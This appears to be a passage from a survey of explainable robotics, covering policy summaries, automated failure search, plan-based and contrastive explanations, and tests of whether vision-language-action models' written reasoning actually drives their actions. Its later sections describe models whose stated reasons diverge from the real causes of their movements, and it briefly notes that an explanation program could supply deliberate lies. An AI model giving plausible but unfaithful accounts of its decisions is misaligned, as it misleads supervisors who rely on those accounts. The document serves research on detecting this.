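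The evidence on delegation is weaker. People who had seen contrasting boards let the agent play most often, but their rate differed significantly only from that of the random-board group (p = 0.02, one-sided test). Delegating more often is also not necessarily better. More encouragingly, people in the contrasting-board group who let the agent play had better agents than those who played themselves (p = 0.006). The researchers found no such difference in the other groups.

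The groups that saw explanations did not differ significantly in their overall satisfaction with them. People who saw the board they had corrected gave higher ratings for how well they could see the effect of their feedback (5.06, compared with 4.55 among people who saw contrasting boards), but they were much worse at spotting harmful updates.

Solomon and colleagues' program also found the board with the largest difference by using the true scoring rule, which a program for a real robot might not have. Even with that rule, showing people the board with the largest difference can mislead them. If an update loses half a point on each of 17 boards and gains 3 points on one, it is harmful overall, but the program would show people the board on which it helps.

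### Dangers the robot has not recognised

Critical states and HIGHLIGHTS both depend on the robot's estimate of what matters. If a car has not learned to avoid cyclists and one brakes in front of it, the true values of its four actions might be 10, −40, −50 and −60, but the car may estimate them at 10, 9.9, 9.8 and 9.7. The gap is then 0.15, the same as on an open road, so the program leaves out a situation that the passenger needs to see.

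Amir and Amir acknowledge that weak agents may not recognise the states that people would consider important. In their first experiment, people significantly preferred HIGHLIGHTS to the other summaries only for the best-trained Pac-Man player. One explanation they offer is that the less trained players had less accurate action values. Comparing two policies can help if only one has learned to avoid cyclists, because the two may then act differently near a cyclist. If neither has learned this, the comparison may show no difference.

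Huang and colleagues argue that people can learn from what is missing from a robot's critical states. In their example, a car's critical states include stopping for a red light and for someone on a crosswalk, but not for someone who crosses elsewhere. A passenger who notices the gap can be ready to take over when a person steps into the road. By this reasoning, people should leave the robot alone in situations that they do not consider critical or have seen it handle correctly, and take control in situations that they consider critical but the robot does not.

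A viewer can notice such a gap only if they know the task well enough to think of the dangers that should appear. They also need to know that the robot's own estimates determined the selection, or they may assume that someone picked ten interesting moments. They also have to judge how far each example generalizes, for instance whether a car that stops for a pedestrian in daylight would also stop at night.

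Even an expert could misread what is missing from the ten moments. If none shows a cyclist, the car may not have met one during the 10,000 time steps from which the program chose, so the passenger would have no evidence about how it treats them. Or the program may have clustered cyclists with pedestrians and shown only a pedestrian, in which case the car may handle cyclists perfectly well. Viewers would need to know which situations the simulation covered and what each moment represents.

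The Pong study tested whether people notice gaps, and its results give little support to the argument. Just before seeing the policy, participants judged which of six situations were critical, including one like the missing state. Even so, its absence did not significantly lower their trust. Huang and colleagues suggest that people gave the policy the benefit of the doubt because the game was simple. They acknowledge that their method places a heavy burden on the viewer, and propose showing more states to correct wrong inferences.

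A fixed summary may also not let people check for a problem they suspect. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025), in *ASQ-IT*, gave 13 graduate students a simulated car with a planted fault. The car drove normally until it was in the second lane and above another car on the screen, and then tried to hit other vehicles. Eight students used menus to request clips of particular situations, such as the car changing lanes. The other five could watch 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV.

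Four of the eight who could request clips identified the exact trigger, compared with one of the five who could not. The HIGHLIGHTS group started with better guesses, but three of them switched from the right answer to one that was only partly right. Its clips tended to show the moments around a crash but did not always include the trigger. One student said that even 100 videos "wouldn't help me because I need to refute". The groups were too small for firm conclusions, and people who request clips still have to think of the right situation to ask for.

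Another solution is to choose situations without relying on the robot's own values. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a separate network to predict when an agent would fail. A well-trained agent fails too rarely for the network to learn from, so they used data from earlier in the agent's training, when it failed more often. In a driving simulator, where failure meant hitting a wall, their method found a failure in a median of 5 attempts, compared with 1,000 for random testing. The method depends on the earlier versions failing in similar ways to the final one, and on engineers having defined what counts as a failure.

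More recent work extends this kind of search to robots that handle objects. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) looks for small changes in an object's shape that make a robot fail to grasp or insert it. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) estimates how a policy would perform in unusual conditions without running the robot in them.

People can also point out what the robot has missed. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) studies errors that occur because an agent's representation of the world leaves out something important. Its method uses people's corrections and demonstrations to learn where these errors are likely, so that the agent can ask for help there. Corrections were informative because people gave them in direct response to what the agent did, whereas demonstrations sometimes never reached the situations in which the agent would go wrong.

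A summary that included the failures these methods find would have fewer gaps, but a viewer who saw only failures might reject a robot that rarely fails. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is, so that they do not give one event too much weight. Uesato and colleagues' predictor could help with this, because it also reduces the number of test runs needed to estimate how often an agent fails.

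## How does a robot with an explicit plan put its reasons into words?

If a robot chooses its actions using a plan, a map or a list of goals, a program can look up the reason there and turn it into a sentence, so people don't have to guess the rule from clips of the robot's behaviour. An explanation is faithful if it matches what caused the robot's action. Explanations taken from the plan can be faithful by construction, because the same data produced both the action and the explanation.

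### Describing when the robot does something

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, built a system that answers questions such as "When do you stop?" It works with hand-written rules and with policies learned by reinforcement learning, including neural networks. An engineer specifies conditions that a program can check, and the system logs which of them hold each time the robot acts. To answer the question, it looks for the shortest logical description that covers the logged situations in which the robot stopped and excludes the others.

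Suppose an engineer gives a delivery robot three conditions: a person is close, the robot is carrying a load, and its battery is low. These can combine in eight ways, and the robot's log records stops in five of them. It stopped in all four with a person close, and also when nobody was close but it had a load and a low battery.

If two of these situations differ in only one condition, the program can merge them, because that condition made no difference. The four situations with a person close merge into "a person is close". The fifth merges with the matching situation in which a person is close, leaving "carrying a load and battery low". The program puts the result into a sentence template, and the robot answers, "I stop when a person is close, or when I am carrying a load and my battery is low."

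This answer fits the log, but for a learned policy it may not give the cause. For example, a neural network might slow the robot down on shiny floors, but the engineer may have named only rooms, not floor surfaces. The robot might then say that it slows down in the lobby and the kitchen, where the floors are shiny. People could predict its behaviour well from that answer until someone polished the corridor and the robot slowed down there too.

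*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) extended this approach to teams of robots that follow learned policies without a central controller. The order of events is often unclear in such teams, so the program separates conditions that must hold from those that may need to. If someone asks when two robots do task C, the program might answer that task A must be complete and that task B may need to be.

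In one study, 21 participants predicted the team's behaviour significantly better with these answers than with a version of Hayes and Shah's method that explained each robot separately and merged the results. That version was a weak baseline because it could not represent cooperation, so the study shows little about how well the original method explains a single robot. The newer answers can also become unwieldy. For a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, Boggess and colleagues' program extracted 153 conditions for "when" questions, all of them uncertain.

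### Narrating a route

In *Verbalization*, Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016) describe a program that narrates a robot's route. Three settings depend on what the listener needs. For example, an office worker whose delivery is late may only want to know what happened on one trip.

| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Map coordinates; distances, angles and times; left and right turns; landmarks such as rooms and corridors |
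| Part of the route | The whole route; one building or floor; the area around a landmark |
| Detail | Start, finish and totals; a summary of each floor; every stretch of the route |

The program labels the route with the chosen vocabulary, keeps only the relevant part and divides it into segments. It then fills in a sentence template for each segment and joins the sentences with "then".

When a researcher asks for every detail of one route between two offices, the robot begins, "I started from office 3201, then I went through the 3200 corridor", and goes on to mention the lift, a bridge and a kitchen. When someone asks only how far it went on the seventh floor, the robot answers, "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

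Rosenthal and colleagues generated narrations for 24 routes with all 36 combinations of settings. Detailed narrations averaged 55 to 104 words, depending on the vocabulary, and the shortest kind averaged 10 to 18. This shows that the settings work, but the researchers did not test whether listeners found the narrations useful. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024) describes a more recent system that uses a language model to write the narration from the robot's recorded experience.

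A narration can help someone find where a delay occurred, but it does not explain why the robot chose its route. To explain the choice, the program needs access to the robot's goals and the options the robot rejected.

### Reasons from beliefs, desires and preferences

A robot with a belief-desire-intention design stores its beliefs, goals (the "desires") and intentions separately. Its goals and actions form a tree, with the main goal at the top. Each goal branches into either the steps it requires or the alternative ways to achieve it.

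*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of an agent that wants coffee. The kitchen coffee is free but poor, and getting it requires a staff card, which the agent can borrow from a colleague if necessary. Ann, another colleague, has decent coffee in her office, but the agent can get it only when she is there. The shop sells good but expensive coffee.

The agent gets its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?", the program works up the tree from that action and collects six reasons:

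- The agent wanted coffee from the kitchen.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred using its own card to borrowing one.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

Most of these reasons are irrelevant if the person only wants to know why the agent did not borrow a card. A contrastive explanation says why the robot did one thing and not a named alternative. To produce one, the program finds the point in the tree where the two actions diverge and drops the reasons that apply equally to both. Here it drops the agent's desire for kitchen coffee and Ann's absence, which would have been the same whichever card the agent used. The answer to "Why did you get your own card instead of a colleague's?" is therefore "I had my own card, and I prefer using it."

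People often ask "why?" without naming the alternative they have in mind. The program then compares the robot's action with every action that could have replaced it, and keeps a reason if it helps explain the choice over at least one of them.

Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. As the full explanations grew beyond ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same. This matters for robots with large plans, which could take minutes to read out a full explanation.

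### Did people prefer the shorter answers?

Winikoff's study, published in February 2026, divided people into three groups, who saw full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Everyone read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. The analysis covered 104 of the 161 people who responded.

People who saw the contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than people who saw full explanations. Median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 out of 5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones (p = 0.009). For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17 (p = 0.042). But people did not rate the contrastive explanations significantly higher for quality in any scenario, and they were no more likely to say that the level of detail was about right.

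With no explanation, median trust was 3.33 for the pancake robot and 3.5 for the drone, and trust did not differ significantly with either kind of explanation. (The paper swaps the two medians for full explanations here, but full explanations have the lowest medians either way.) In two scenarios, people who saw no explanation were significantly more confident that the system had acted correctly than people who saw the full one. The study gives some reason to prefer contrastive explanations to full ones, but no clear evidence that either is better than no explanation.

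At the end, everyone saw both explanations for each scenario and said which they preferred.

| What the system did | Contrastive explanation | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| Mixed the ingredients by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Flew towards a charging station | It was not yet at the station | Full |
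| Gave supplies to a rescuer | It was with the rescuer and had the undelivered supplies | Not significant |
| Flew towards the depot | It was not at the depot and had no supplies | Not significant |

When a program has to guess the alternative, it can leave out the reason a reader wants, as the spatula result shows. The program compared using the spatula with tossing the pancake in the air, so its explanation didn't mention that the first side was cooked. Readers therefore couldn't learn from it why the robot had flipped the pancake at that moment. Similarly, the explanation for flying to the charging station left out the low battery. Winikoff recommends letting people name the alternative themselves.

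The trust result may be due more to the explanations' length than to contrast. The full explanation for fetching the ingredients included both "I have not collected the ingredients" and "I have not collected everything I need". The contrastive versions in the pancake scenarios gave one reason and did not mention an alternative, so any short explanation might have worked as well. Two of the full explanations for the drone also wrongly gave its task as guiding a rescuer when it was delivering supplies. That error could have lowered trust in the drone, but it cannot explain the result for the pancake robot.

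Another concern is that Winikoff removed 27 people because their answers to a short trust question did not match their answers to a longer set, so the final sample depended partly on the outcome being measured. Both systems also behaved sensibly throughout, so higher trust was appropriate, but the study did not test whether contrastive explanations would help people notice a bad decision or predict the system's next decision. An earlier driving study that Winikoff cites found that contrastive explanations did not significantly improve understanding, although they helped people decide who was accountable for a collision or near miss.

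### Correcting what the person believes

Even a well-chosen contrast can fail if the person doesn't know a fact that the robot's decision depends on. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) describes a method for finding this fact, called model reconciliation. The program starts with the robot's model of the task and an estimate of the model that the person thinks the robot is using. It then searches for the smallest correction to the person's model that would make the robot's plan the best one available.

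For example, a wheeled robot called Fetch has to tuck in its arm before it drives or it may topple over. Someone who does not know this expects it to pick up a block and set off, so tucking in the arm looks like a wasted step. To correct this, the explanation needs to give only one fact, that the arm must be tucked in before the robot can move.

If H is the person's model and E is a set of corrections, the program looks for the smallest E for which

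cost of the robot's plan in H + E = lowest cost of any plan in H + E.

Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a storeroom to a laboratory. It takes the back corridor, which is 35 metres long. The person waiting for the parcel expected the robot to use the main corridor, which is only 20 metres long, because they did not know builders had blocked it.

They also think a third route, through the workshop, is 45 metres long, but a new door has shortened it to 30. They do not know that the route has a step the robot cannot climb. The table shows how their map would look after they learned different combinations of these facts.

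| Facts the person learns | Main corridor | Workshop | Back corridor | Best route on their map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 m | 45 m | 35 m | Main corridor |
| The workshop route is shorter | 20 m | 30 m | 35 m | Main corridor |
| The workshop has a step | 20 m | Impassable | 35 m | Main corridor |
| Both facts about the workshop | 20 m | Impassable | 35 m | Main corridor |
| The main corridor is blocked | Impassable | 45 m | 35 m | Back corridor |
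| The main corridor is blocked and the workshop route is shorter | Impassable | 30 m | 35 m | Workshop |
| The main corridor is blocked and the workshop has a step | Impassable | Impassable | 35 m | Back corridor |
| All three | Impassable | Impassable | 35 m | Back corridor |

The program first checks the person's map, on which the main corridor is best. It then tries each fact on its own and finds that the blockage is enough to explain the robot's route. When the person asks, "Why did you take the back corridor?", the robot answers, "The main corridor is blocked." Sreedharan and colleagues call this kind of answer a minimally complete explanation.

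That answer may no longer explain the robot's route once the person learns more. If they hear about the new door, the way through the workshop will look five metres shorter than the back corridor, and the robot's route will seem wrong again. A longer answer, "The main corridor is blocked, and there is a step in the workshop that I cannot climb", will still explain the route whatever else they learn from the robot's map. The shortest answer of this kind is called a minimally monotonic explanation. It might suit someone who works with the robot every day, while a visitor may need only the first answer.

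If the person names an alternative, the program only has to show that the robot's plan is at least as good as that one. Someone who already knows about the blockage and the new door might ask, "Why didn't you go through the workshop?" The robot would then need to mention only the step.

The search can be slow. Three differences between the models give eight possible sets of corrections, but 20 give more than a million. For each set it checks, the program has to work out whether a better plan exists. Sreedharan and colleagues describe faster checks, but with these the program sometimes accepts an explanation even though another plan still looks better to the person.

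The method also requires a good estimate of what the person believes. If that estimate wrongly includes knowledge of the blockage, the program will find nothing to explain. Another assumption is that people can find the best plan in their own model, which is easy with three corridors but not with a schedule for a whole warehouse.

Sreedharan and colleagues report two kinds of user study. In the first, people judged a simulated robot's routes through a building and could request facts missing from their floor map. Most correctly identified whether the routes were possible and whether they were the best available. The book does not compare them with people who received no explanation, so it is unclear how much the missing facts helped. In the second, participants explained a route to a teammate whose map might differ from theirs. When the researchers asked them to give as little information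 as possible, most of their explanations were minimally complete. People therefore seem to find this way of explaining natural, at least for routes.

An explanation of this kind can be faithful but false. If the builders have left and the main corridor is open, but the robot's map has not changed, "The main corridor is blocked" is still the real reason for its route. The book also covers deliberate lies. A program that can work out which belief would satisfy a person could supply a false one. The explanation is therefore faithful only if the program takes its corrections from the robot's own model.

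### Giving the chance of success

A robot that has learned by trial and error may have no plan, only a value for each action. These values mean little to most people. In *Explainable robotic systems* (2020), Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues propose converting each value into the chance of completing the task. In their sample answer, a robot arm explains that it grabbed an object because this gave it a 59 per cent chance of sorting everything correctly, compared with 38 per cent for moving left.

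They estimate the chance in three ways. The simplest is to record every attempt and divide the number of times an action was part of a success by the number of times the robot took it. Early failures still count, so the estimate can be too low for a robot that has improved. If an action led to success 30 times in the first 100 attempts and 90 times in the next 100, the robot would report 60 per cent.

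The second method learns the chance of success alongside the action values, by nudging an estimate up or down after each step. The third needs no extra memory, because it calculates the chance directly from the action's value Q and the reward R for completing the task. If actions always have their intended effect, the formula is

chance of success ≈ 1 + ½ log₁₀(Q / R),

with any result below 0 or above 1 moved to the nearest limit.

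In a simulated task with six rooms, this formula gave results close to the recorded success rates, with a mean squared error below 0.01. But it can underestimate the chance of success when success is many steps away. In the robot arm's training, a reward lost 10 per cent of its value for each step of delay, and sorting all the objects took at least 18 steps. If the arm were certain to receive the full reward of 3, but only after 18 steps, the action's value would be about 3 × 0.9¹⁸, or 0.45, and the formula would give a 59 per cent chance of success.

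The sample answer has the same figure, 59 per cent. The real arm received some of its reward along the way, so its situation was not identical, but its 59 per cent may partly reflect how long the task takes. The researchers could not check the figure against recorded success rates, because the arm worked from camera images and there were too many possible situations.

The stated reason may also not be the real one. The robot picks actions by their value, which takes speed into account, so it may choose a fast route with a 90 per cent chance of success over a slow one with 95 per cent. It could truthfully report both numbers, but not that it chose the route for its chance of success. Cruz and colleagues had not yet automated the sentences, and they describe their test with a real robot and an end user as a proof of concept.

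### Who supplies the vocabulary?

A person has to decide in advance what a robot can talk about. Rosenthal and colleagues' robot could mention a kitchen because its map had a label for one. Boggess and colleagues use knowledge of the task to choose which conditions might matter. Winikoff's software selected the reasons, but a person put them into English. In the corridor example, someone has to give the map a way to represent a step and record which robots cannot climb it. This is manageable in a warehouse but much harder in a home, where a sock or a sleeping dog might be the reason for a detour.

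A robot controlled by a neural network may steer round the builders without storing anything that corresponds to "blocked corridor". Sreedharan and colleagues point out that a network's internal representations may not translate into human terms, and describe training a system to express them in an agreed vocabulary. Winikoff suggests building a graph of the robot's observed behaviour and attributing beliefs and intentions to it. Both approaches could extend plan-based explanation to learned robots, but the explanation would come from a second model, and someone would have to check that this model matched the robot's network. A language model removes the need to write the vocabulary by hand, but its explanations may not reflect how the robot made its decision.

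## Can language models explain a robot truthfully?

A language model has learned from large amounts of text how people talk about kitchens, traffic and mistakes, so it can produce a plausible reason for almost any movement a robot makes. Whether that reason matches the actual cause of the movement depends on how the explanation is connected to the robot's controller.

Some engineers give the robot's records to a separate language model, which writes an account of the robot's behaviour. Others train the network that controls the robot to write out its reasoning before the robot acts.

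### Accounts written from a robot's records

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, used a separate language model to explain why robots failed at household tasks. In one of their simulations, a robot has to boil water but drops the full pot on the way to the stove. The system works through the recording as follows:

1. It labels the objects in the camera images and uses depth readings to locate them. Fixed rules turn the locations into relations, such as the pot being inside the sink. It also matches each loud sound to a label from a list, such as running water or something dropping.
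2. It writes a caption for each moment when a relation changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a step of its plan.
3. It asks GPT-4, a language model, whether the robot achieved each step. The answer is yes until 44 seconds in, when the robot tries to put the pot on the fourth burner with nothing in its gripper.
4. It gives GPT-4 all the captions up to that point and asks for the cause. One caption records the sound of something dropping at 36 seconds, so GPT-4 answers that the robot dropped the pot then.

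If every step succeeded but the task still failed, the system gives GPT-4 the plan and the final state of the kitchen. This is how it found that another robot had put the pot on one burner and turned on a different one.

Across 100 simulated failures, where the simulator supplied the object labels, human judges found 88 per cent of the explanations correct and informative when the robot had carried out a plan badly, and 84 per cent when the plan itself was wrong. In 30 real recordings, where software had to recognise the objects, the figures were 69 and 79 per cent. The explanations also helped a language model plan how to recover from badly executed tasks. Its plans worked 79 per cent of the time with the explanation and 42 per cent without it.

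These explanations describe events rather than a robot's decisions. In the real recordings, a person steered the arm and acted out the failures, so the robot made no decisions to explain. If a neural network had been controlling the gripper, the captions would have shown that the pot fell but not why the network loosened its grip. *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, which compares its own narration system with REFLECT, also scores explanations by whether they match the known cause of the failure. That is a good test for someone repairing a robot, but it does not measure whether the text reflects how a controller chose its action.

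### A robot guide dog that describes its path

A separate model can also describe what a robot is about to do. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, a study from October 2026, a four-legged robot led people along a hallway while a language model produced spoken comments of up to eight words. Two of the 12 participants were blind or visually impaired, and the other ten wore eye masks. Everyone tried three versions and rated each from 1 to 5.

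| What the language model received | Time between comments | Average satisfaction with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby obstacles | 3 seconds | 3.30 |
| Nearby obstacles and the planned path | 3 seconds | 3.74 |
| Obstacles from several camera frames and the planned path | 2 seconds | 3.26 |

People rated the middle version best, but only its lead in satisfaction over the version with more frequent comments was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.038). Its lead over the version without the planned path was not significant, and neither was its lead in trust over the version with more frequent comments (p = 0.063).

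Few differences on individual questions remained significant after correction either. The middle version's leads in usefulness and completeness did (corrected p = 0.046 for both), but its leads in detail and in giving appropriate information did not. The correction appears to account for the three comparisons between versions but not for the 21 questions, so even the significant differences could be due to chance.

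The planned path ties the comments to the robot's next movement, but it does not include the planner's reasons. Both versions that used the path occasionally announced a turn that was not there, and the object detector missed walls and support beams, which some people bumped into. Yet both visually impaired participants liked how definite the robot sounded, and one said that "it wasn't guessing". A language model can sound just as confident when it announces a false turn as a real one, so listeners can't judge its accuracy from its tone.

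Some sighted participants found the most frequent comments excessive. Eight words every two seconds would be 240 words a minute, much faster than people usually talk. The two visually impaired participants did not report being overloaded, and liked hearing about an obstacle both from a distance and close up. They also preferred words such as "near" to the exact distances that some sighted participants wanted.

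Speech also reaches everyone nearby, so the long-winded explanations that Mazzola and colleagues warn about are especially disruptive in groups. If one of three people working with a robot asks why it paused, a full answer holds up the other two. The researchers suggest that robots use their bodies to convey part of the message and give everyday users simpler explanations than they give developers. In a group, a robot could give one short reason aloud and add detail only if someone asks.

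### Reasoning written by the model that acts

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes in images and instructions and outputs robot actions, sometimes with text. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained one to write several steps of reasoning before moving a robot arm. The model restates the task, makes a plan, picks the current step and names a direction, such as "move left". It then gives the positions of the gripper and the objects before outputting the movement.

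On a set of difficult tasks filmed from a familiar camera angle, the arm succeeded 66 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for a similar model without the written reasoning. The reasoning also helped people find faults. When the arm reached for a hammer instead of a screwdriver, people could see from the text that it had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver. In another test, a person could interrupt the arm once to comment, and ChatGPT rewrote the reasoning to match the comment. Success on the hardest tasks rose from 32 to 80 per cent.

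Better performance does not show that a robot's reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the robot chose its actions. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) distinguish faithful reasoning from reasoning that improves the robot's actions. For example, writing about the objects in a scene could make a network better at locating them even if the reasons it gives have no effect on what the robot does.

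The training text used by Zawalski and colleagues is another reason for caution. They extracted the arm's movements from recordings of people steering it, then had Google's Gemini model write plans and reasons to fit, so none of the reasons came from the people who had steered. The trained network writes its text before it acts and can use that text to choose an action, but it can also choose an action from the image without using the text. The researchers acknowledge that it could write one plan and follow another, although they found that the text and the actions usually matched.

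Commercial systems raise the same question. Google DeepMind (2025) said that Gemini Robotics 1.5, which controls a robot, made its decisions more transparent because it can describe its thinking in words. A second model plans the task and sends it an instruction for each step. In the 2026 generation, Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a model that talks with people and makes plans, while a separate vision-language-action model handles the movement. One such action model, Gemini Robotics On-Device, outputs only numerical actions (Google DeepMind, 2026). The planning model can report which instruction it sent, but that does not explain why the other model moved the arm as it did.

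Driving models are similar. LINGO-2, which the British company Wayve introduced in 2024, produces a commentary as it drives. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) generates a short "Chain of Causation" that links each driving decision to its causes, and its developers used reinforcement learning to make the reasoning and the driving more consistent with each other. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), one network takes in the camera images and the car's recent motion and generates the reasoning. A second network plans the path using the first one's internal record of the images, the motion and the text. The reasoning can therefore influence the path, but the path can also depend on the images and motion alone.

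### A plausible explanation that is false

Suppose a delivery robot is travelling along a pavement. A person is standing by the wall on the right, and a lamp post casts a shadow across the robot's path. The robot swerves 0.8 metres to the left because its network has learned to steer round dark shapes on the ground. Its text reads, "I moved left to avoid a person."

A video of the scene would be consistent with that sentence, because there was a person and moving left took the robot away from them. To find the real cause, an engineer has to rerun the scene with something changed.

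| What the engineer changes | What the robot does | What its text gives as the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Swerves left | Avoiding a person |
| Replaces the text with "The path is clear, so I will go straight" | Swerves left | Replaced by the engineer |
| Removes the person from the images | Swerves left | Keeping clear of the wall |
| Removes the shadow from the images | Goes straight | Passing a person at a safe distance |

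Replacing the text of the robot's explanation doesn't change its movement, so the robot is not acting on its stated reason. Removing the person changes the explanation but not the movement, while removing the shadow stops the swerve. A supervisor who believed the original explanation would expect the robot to go straight on an empty pavement and to give people room on a cloudy day, and could be wrong about both.

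Researchers have run similar tests on real models. They change the text, change the scene, or check whether the robot does what its text describes.

### Changing the text

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested the model DeepThinkVLA on ten tabletop tasks with a simulated arm. They swapped object names in the instruction, in the model's reasoning or in both, so "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". Each row of the table covers 600 attempts.

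| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Names swapped | 76.5% |
| Names swapped | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Names swapped | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

The last two rows show that the written reasoning influences the arm. The instruction was equally wrong in both, but correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points. The arm did not always follow the reasoning, though. With a correct instruction, it completed the right task in about three quarters of attempts even though its reasoning named the wrong objects. In three other sets of tasks, where less depended on language, swapping the names in the reasoning lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

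Another test cuts the model's reasoning short and forces it to act. *Fast ECoT* (2025) treats a large change in the action as a sign that the missing reasoning steps mattered. Its models' actions changed relatively little when they skipped reasoning altogether, probably because the developers had started from a model that could act without reasoning.

The presence of text can matter even if its meaning does not. To separate the two, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared each edit with a harmless paraphrase:

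effect of an edit = change in path after the edit − change in path after a paraphrase.

They then divided this by how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. For Alpamayo-1.5, the 2026 successor to Alpamayo-R1, rewriting the reasoning to give a wrong decision moved the path by an average of 0.64 metres. Blanking the cameras moved it by 3.28 metres, so the edit had 19 per cent of that effect. The table gives results for three models on the same set of real driving events. The last column covers only events in which the model's original text committed it to moving left or right.

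| Model | Effect of deleting the text | Effect of a wrong decision in the text | Path ended on the stated side |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 26% | 10% | 89% |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 7% | 15% | 49% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.2% | 19% | 46% |

AutoVLA's path depended more on having some text than on the text's content. Alpamayo-1.5 responded to a wrong decision, but deleting its reasoning had little more effect than rewording it. The model could evidently produce nearly the same path without the reasoning.

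Blanking the cameras is a drastic change, so 19 per cent of its effect is not negligible. A weak response to false text can also be desirable. A car should still stop for a pedestrian if someone edits its reasoning to read "the path is clear". But if the car would stop regardless of the text, the text does not cause it to stop.

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, found an even weaker connection in driving models they had trained. When they replaced the decision in one model's reasoning with an incompatible one, its planning score fell only from 92.56 to 92.39 out of 100. A model trained without images or reasoning scored 92.92. Removing information about the car's current state, recent motion and navigation goal lowered the score to 54.56.

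These scores covered only the next three seconds of driving, which a model can often predict by continuing the car's current motion. Models would need to reason more in a test of sudden hazards. But the results show that a model can learn to write sensible explanations for its driving while hardly using them.

### Changing the scene

Song and colleagues also found a real case like that of the robot and the shadow. They mirrored the sideways part of a car's recorded motion, so that a history of drifting left became one of drifting right, without changing the camera images. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction, but in every case they inspected for one model, the written reasoning still supported the original direction. The plan was based on the motion history, but someone reading the reasoning would have thought it was based on the road ahead.

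Manalu and colleagues instead edited the camera images to remove the object that a model had named as its reason, along with the object's shadows and reflections, and ran the model again. The new text consistently stopped mentioning the object, which suggests that the models' descriptions depend on what is in the images. But the path did not always change to match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5 first planned to "nudge right" because of a stopped truck. Without the truck, its text changed to nudging left because of another vehicle, but the path stayed about the same.

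This test can miss the real cause because it removes only what the model's explanation mentions. An engineer who erased the person from the delivery robot's images would learn that the person was not the cause, but would still have to identify the shadow as a possible cause.

Foutter and colleagues added hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to images of 66 driving scenes. They then used Gemini to judge whether each model's reasoning and path responded appropriately. Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning did so in 16.9 per cent of scenes and its path in 15.4 per cent, but both did in only 4.6 per cent. In one scene, its text described yielding to a cyclist while its path steered without slowing down. The models had never trained on AI-generated images, so these figures are a poor guide to how often they would miss a real cyclist. The results still show that a correct sentence about a hazard is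 weak evidence that the car will avoid it.

### Comparing words with actions

The simplest test is whether a robot does what its text describes. Across a larger set of scenes from another source, AutoVLA's path ended on the side given in its text in 187 of 202 cases. Alpamayo-1.5's did so in 71 of 155, slightly worse than chance. This test may count some small movements as mismatches even when the text is right, because a car that moves slightly left within its lane on a road that bends right can still end up on the right. Even so, Alpamayo-1.5's "left" and "right" paths ended only 1 centimetre apart at the median, so the direction in its text was almost useless for predicting where the car would go.

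Agreement between a robot's text and its actions doesn't prove that the text is faithful either. AutoVLA's text matched its path most often, yet changing the decision in the text had the least effect on its path. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could be shaping both the text and the path. If an instruction makes a car both write "turning left" and turn left, the text predicts the turn without causing it. That may be enough for a passenger who wants to know what the car will do next, but not for an engineer who hopes to change the car's behaviour by editing its text.

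Foutter and colleagues checked more of the chain from scene to path. They tested whether the description matched the scene, the justification followed from the description, the manoeuvre followed from the justification, and the path fitted both the manoeuvre and the justification. A model trained only to imitate examples passed all these checks in 27.7 per cent of about 20,000 driving scenes. Further training that rewarded accurate paths raised this to 43.4 per cent. Adding a reward for consistency raised it to 61.4 per cent, but the average path error was about 4 per cent larger than with the accuracy reward alone.

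Gemini ran the checks, and its verdicts matched those of most human annotators on 87 to 95 per cent of examples, depending on the check. But Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model could pass every check and still choose its path without using the text. Rewarding consistency could teach a model to write explanations that better match its driving without making it use them to decide how to drive.

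### People rationalise too

One objection is that these tests hold robots to a standard people do not meet. People are often sincere but wrong about why they did something. A driver who swerved at a shadow might honestly remember avoiding a pedestrian. Nobody expects drivers to prove what caused each turn of the wheel.

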